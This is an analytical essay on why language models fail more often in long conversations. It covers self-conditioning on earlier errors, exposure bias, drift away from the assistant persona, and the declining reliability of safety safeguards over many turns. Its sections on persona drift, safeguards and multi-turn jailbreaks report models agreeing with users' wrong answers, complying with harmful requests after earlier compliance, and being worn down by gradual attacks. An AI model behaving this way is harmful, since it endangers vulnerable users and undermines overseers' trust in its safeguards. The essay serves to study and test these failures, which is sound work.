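Anthropic's forecast treats p(x) as fixed when a query arrives, but in a long conversation the model has written part of the query. By the tenth turn, the prompt contains nine of the model's own responses. A single unlikely token or response can therefore leave the model continuing a kind of text that was rare in its training data.

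If the model then fails, the failure is rare in both senses. It is sampling-rare if we treat the opening message as the input, because few conversations that start with that message take this course. But the full history can also be treated as the input, and then the failure is input-rare, because the model often fails on that history but seldom receives it.

### The effect of one slip over twenty turns

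Suppose a model errs on 1% of turns while its history is free of errors, and on 30% of turns once the history contains at least one. The first t − 1 turns are all correct with probability 0.99ᵗ⁻¹, so the chance of an error on turn t is

0.99ᵗ⁻¹ × 0.01 + (1 − 0.99ᵗ⁻¹) × 0.30

The error rate rises from 1% on the first turn to 6% on the twentieth. The table compares the totals with those of a model that errs on 1% of turns regardless of its history.

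| Turns | Chance of any error | Average errors without feedback | Average errors with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.00 | 11.6 |

Feedback starts only after the first error, so it adds errors to conversations that already have one without changing the chance that a conversation has any. Over 20 turns, 82% of conversations have no errors with either model, but the rest average about four errors with feedback and 1.1 without it. A test that used only clean histories would give both models the same error rate of 1%.

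The size of the effect depends on how many later turns an error affects. If only the previous turn matters, so that one correct answer brings the error rate back to 1%, a 20-turn conversation has 0.28 errors on average instead of 0.72.

### Compounding errors and exposure bias

Researchers first analysed this problem in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. A program that copies a careful driver may drift slightly towards the edge of the road. The driver never drifted there, so the recordings don't show how to steer back.

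Ross and Bagnell published a bound on the damage in 2010. As *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains, if the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε at each step, and the task has H steps, its total loss compared with the expert is at most about

min{H, εH²}

The first mistake can happen at any of H steps, with probability ε at each, and it can spoil at most H steps. With ε at 1% and 20 steps, the bound is four lost steps. The model in the worked example loses far fewer, partly because after a mistake it still gets 70% of its turns right.

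One remedy is to let the learner ask the expert what to do in situations its own mistakes create. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) lists many experiments in which this helped, but suggests that some of the benefit may have other causes. According to the 2020 paper, asking the expert can't improve on plain copying in the worst case. Errors also don't always have to compound. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a result that a different training objective can remove the penalty for longer tasks if the choices are discrete, as tokens are.

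In language models, the same mismatch is known as exposure bias. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token of human-written text, but in use it continues its own text. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) found in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* that this causes errors to accumulate and makes the text worse, and that perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts existing text, does not capture this accumulation.

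*Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) reports contrary evidence from an earlier experiment, in which a model continued 100-token openings of four kinds: real text, the model's own text, real text with its words shuffled, and random tokens. The model recovered from the damaged openings and wrote text of reasonable quality. The results of the two studies differ on how quickly a model returns to normal, which accounts for the difference between 0.28 and 0.72 errors in the worked example.

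### Mistakes in long tasks

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested the feedback with a task so simple that most models could do any one step almost perfectly. Each model received a dictionary assigning a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers checked only whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, so an early mistake did not automatically make later turns wrong.

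Accuracy per turn still fell as the conversation grew. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters remained almost perfectly accurate, so length alone had little effect on them. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. Because the researchers controlled the errors in the history, the experiment shows that past errors cause new ones, which a correlation between errors could not show.

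They also report that even the best of the small models, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Self-conditioning can't explain these first mistakes, because the history contains no errors before them.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when they were all correct. Their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may also have made these models less inclined to continue patterns in the conversation. Reasoning is now standard in the leading models, so this feedback is probably weaker in them, at least on tasks where the model can work out each answer from scratch.

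The evidence on realistic tasks is less precise. The researchers read published notes on failed agent runs and judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% in a simulated online shop and 48% in simulated household tasks resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that deciding which steps were wrong is subjective in such tasks. In one example, an agent kept rewording the same search and paging through irrelevant results.

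Refusals also tend to persist. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) asked models a series of related questions and treated each conversation as a Markov chain with two states: the latest response either showed a given behaviour or did not. The table gives averages for three open-weight models using greedy decoding.

| Behaviour | Rate after a response without it | Rate after a response with it |
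|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer (TriviaQA) | 32% | 44% |
| Wrong answer (Natural Questions) | 62% | 74% |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 11% | 25% |
| Refusing a harmful request (SORRY-Bench) | 33% | 90% |

The last row implies that models complied with a harmful request 67% of the time when they had just complied with another, but only 10% of the time when they had just refused one. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed largely similar patterns.

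These figures probably overstate the influence of history. The researchers ordered the questions so that neighbouring ones were alike, and a model that refuses one request would often refuse a similar one even without seeing the first. The persistence weakened when they shuffled the questions. Simhi and colleagues attribute this to the loss of a coherent topic, but it would also happen if neighbouring questions in the original order had similar values of p(x).

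### Instructions that arrive over several turns

Users often explain what they want a little at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. They ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming and arithmetic.

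Models performed an average of 39% worse when they received the instruction gradually than when they received it all at once. GPT-4.1's score on database queries, for example, fell from 93.0% to 46.0%. Splitting the instruction into pieces lost little information, since models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they received all the pieces as a list in one message. The gradual conversations even had an advantage, because they ended as soon as any of the model's attempts was correct.

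The models often guessed at missing details, proposed a full solution too early and then relied on it. Most of the drop in performance came from inconsistency between runs. Over ten runs of the same instruction, the score near the top of the range fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers ended the gradual conversation with one message that restated everything. The table gives the average scores on four tasks.

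| What the model received | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All the pieces in one message, in a new conversation | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece at a time | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One piece at a time, then all of them restated | 66.5% | 76.6% |

In the first and last rows, the final message contains the same information, so the gaps of about 18 and 14 percentage points are a fair estimate of the harm from the earlier conversation. Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation is going badly to put their requirements in one message and start again.

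The reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others, even though reasoning had removed self-conditioning in the running totals. One likely cause is that their responses were a third longer on average and so contained more assumptions, which the models later confused with what the user had asked for. All 15 models are now old, so the 39% figure may not apply to current ones.

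### Drift away from the assistant persona

Some conversation histories change the character a model plays. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three open-weight models while they played 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost. They subtracted the average activity in these roles from the activity during ordinary assistant responses. The difference is a direction, the assistant axis, that they could use to measure how far a model had moved from its usual persona.

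Other language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis during coding and writing help, but drifted far from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. Users caused drift without attempting a jailbreak, by describing emotional troubles or pressing the model to reflect on its own nature.

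Drift made harmful responses possible but not certain. The researchers put a model into different roles on the first turn and made a harmful request on the second. The further the first response was from the assistant end, the more often the second response was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful responses as the demon.

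The drift may depend less directly on the model's own text than self-conditioning does. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's next position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from its previous position. This suggests that the model mostly responds to what the user has just written. Its earlier responses could still affect the drift by influencing what the user writes next.

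### Models talking to copies of themselves

When two copies of a model talk to each other, each copy's output becomes the other's input, with no human messages in between. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. The conversations began similarly across models, but each model then settled into its own typical style. Claude Haiku 4.5 increasingly commented on the conversation itself, while Grok 4.1 remained the most argumentative.

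Their score for how well these styles separate would exceed 1 for any data, because the formula adds both models' own spread to the distance between their averages and divides by the spread of one. The scores above 1 for every model are therefore little evidence of separation. Two other results are more convincing. Selected debates ended in similar places when the researchers repeated them with three random seeds, and the separate styles also appeared when neither copy had a side to defend.

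Ko and Geiping also describe Anthropic's finding that more than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to symbols with almost no words. One suggested explanation is that each copy responds with a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone. If so, the conversation history becomes an unusual input through many small, likely steps rather than one unlikely sample. Sampling only the first response, even a million times, would not reveal this pattern.

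In mixed pairs, some models had more influence than others. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way towards its partner's usual style, and Claude Haiku about a quarter. An agent that behaves well with copies of itself may therefore behave differently with another company's agent.

### Safeguards in long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged a similar weakness in ChatGPT. It said that safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that breaks its safety rules after many more messages.

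OpenAI has since changed both its models and its tests. A week later, its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced plans to send some sensitive conversations to reasoning models. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a new test that uses long conversations especially likely to cause failures. OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on this test.

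OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports further gains in May 2026, with safe responses in long test conversations increasing by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the 50% increase could be a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. ChatGPT can now also carry short safety notes from one conversation to the next, which preserve warning signs that would otherwise be lost when a new conversation starts.

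Like OpenAI's other tests of difficult cases, these tests don't show how often safeguards fail in ordinary long conversations. Replaying real conversations helps estimate that rate, but an older model wrote part of those conversations, so the replays can miss mistakes that only the new model would make.

### Sharpening before and after the first slip

Sharpening makes the first slip less likely when that slip is a rare sample. If each turn has one right and one wrong response, sharpening with the fourth power, as earlier, cuts a 1% error rate to about one in 100 million. If the error rate after the slip is 30%, the same sharpening cuts it to 3.3%, but if it is 70%, sharpening raises it to 97%.

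Suppose instead that the model makes its first error on a prompt it always fails, with 15 turns left, and then errs 70% of the time. It will make about 10.5 further errors without sharpening and 14.5 with it.

Sharpening can also trap a model in a loop. Suppose a model has repeated a sentence three times and now has a 75% chance of repeating it again. If that chance stays the same, ordinary sampling has only about a 6% chance of producing ten more repeats in a row, but greedy decoding will keep repeating the sentence until something else changes the text. Ko and Geiping cite research that found a related pattern in repeated paraphrasing, where the text ended up alternating between two versions.

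In experiments, lower temperatures have helped much less in conversations than with single prompts. Laban and colleagues measured the gap, in percentage points, between a model's good and bad runs at two temperatures.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, full instruction | 17.8 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o, one piece at a time | 41.0 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o mini, full instruction | 16.0 | 6.8 |
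| GPT-4o mini, one piece at a time | 49.8 | 51.0 |

The simulated user still used temperature 1 in these conversations, which accounts for some of the remaining variation. But a gap of about 30 points remained even when both the user and the model used temperature zero, because one different token early on can change the rest of the conversation. Sinha and colleagues found the same decline in accuracy at temperature zero, and majority voting helped only marginally.

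Changing the conversation history works better. When Sinha and colleagues showed a model only its most recent turns, it stayed accurate for longer. This works for keeping a running total, which needs only the latest figure, but not for tasks that depend on much earlier messages. Asking models to check their earlier answers had mixed results, partly because the checks contained mistakes and used up the context window.

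Another approach adjusts the model's internal activity. Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the assistant axis and pushed the activity back whenever it fell below that minimum. On jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona, this cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. Unlike sharpening, the correction can still work after the conversation has gone wrong, because it changes which responses are most likely.

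### Multi-turn attacks as repeated attempts

Attackers also use long conversations, often to approach a harmful request gradually. Each turn gives the attacker another attempt, so a multi-turn attack can succeed more often than a single message even if the conversation history doesn't weaken the model. If a single message succeeds 5% of the time, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed about 40% of the time, whether the attacker makes them in one conversation or in ten.

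Xiaoxue Yang and colleagues made this comparison in *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (August 2025), using automated attacks on several commercial models. They concluded that multi-turn attacks were roughly equivalent to resampling single-turn attacks, once they accounted for an attacker's ability to learn from the model's refusals. This seriously challenges the idea that long conversations are uniquely dangerous. Angell and colleagues also obtained harmful responses from Llama 3.1 8B to most of their requests through repetition alone, without any conversation.

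Equal averages don't prove that history has no effect, however, because an average over many attacks could hide effects in both directions. If a refusal makes another refusal more likely, continuing the conversation is less effective than starting a new one. Suppose the first attempt has a 5% chance of success and each later one only 2%, because the history now contains a refusal. The chance of at least one success is then 21% over ten turns of the same conversation, compared with 40% over ten new conversations. If the model has already given partial help, the next attempt may instead be more likely to succeed.

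The finding also concerns attackers, who can start a new conversation whenever they like. A person in distress or a company's agent usually continues the same conversation, so a history that raises p(x) can do harm even if it wouldn't help an attacker.

### Resampling a fixed history or starting again

A tester can measure the effect of a conversation's history. After a failure, the tester restores the conversation to the point just before it and draws, say, 100 new responses. The tester then puts the same information and the final request into a single message in a new conversation and draws another 100. The original failure should not count in either total. The table shows how to read some possible results.

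| Failures from the fixed history | Failures from the new conversation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | The extra turns were only extra draws |
| 30% | 1% | The history raised p(x) |
| 1% | 30% | The history lowered p(x) |
| 30% | 30% | The request itself often causes failures |

A few samples are enough to detect a large effect. If the true failure rate from the fixed history is 30%, the chance of seeing no failures in 20 responses is less than one in a thousand.

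When the history does raise p(x), a third set of responses can show whether the user's messages or the model's earlier outputs caused the increase. For this set, the tester keeps the user's messages but replaces the model's earlier responses with ordinary, harmless ones. If the failure rate drops back to 1%, the model's own outputs caused the increase. If it stays at 30%, the user's messages were enough to cause it. The results on the assistant axis suggest that this may be common.

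Testers should compare partial conversations one by one. If they save a random set and resample each from the same point with the same settings, the new endings come from the same distribution as the old ones, so the average failure rate must stay the same. In a study of how alignment narrows outputs, Yang and colleagues had a reasoning model rewrite its answers from the 25th or the 200th token and found that accuracy dropped, more so from the 200th. Resampling alone can't explain this drop, which probably came from which answers they resampled or from some difference in settings or scoring.

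Restarting the whole conversation many times instead measures how often the model reaches a dangerous history. If one conversation in 1,000 reaches a history with a p(x) of 30%, the failure occurs in about one conversation in 3,300. Finding it from the opening message would take thousands of complete conversations, but a few dozen responses sampled from the saved history are enough to confirm it. For an agent, the saved history must also include the files, web pages and tool results as they were at that moment.
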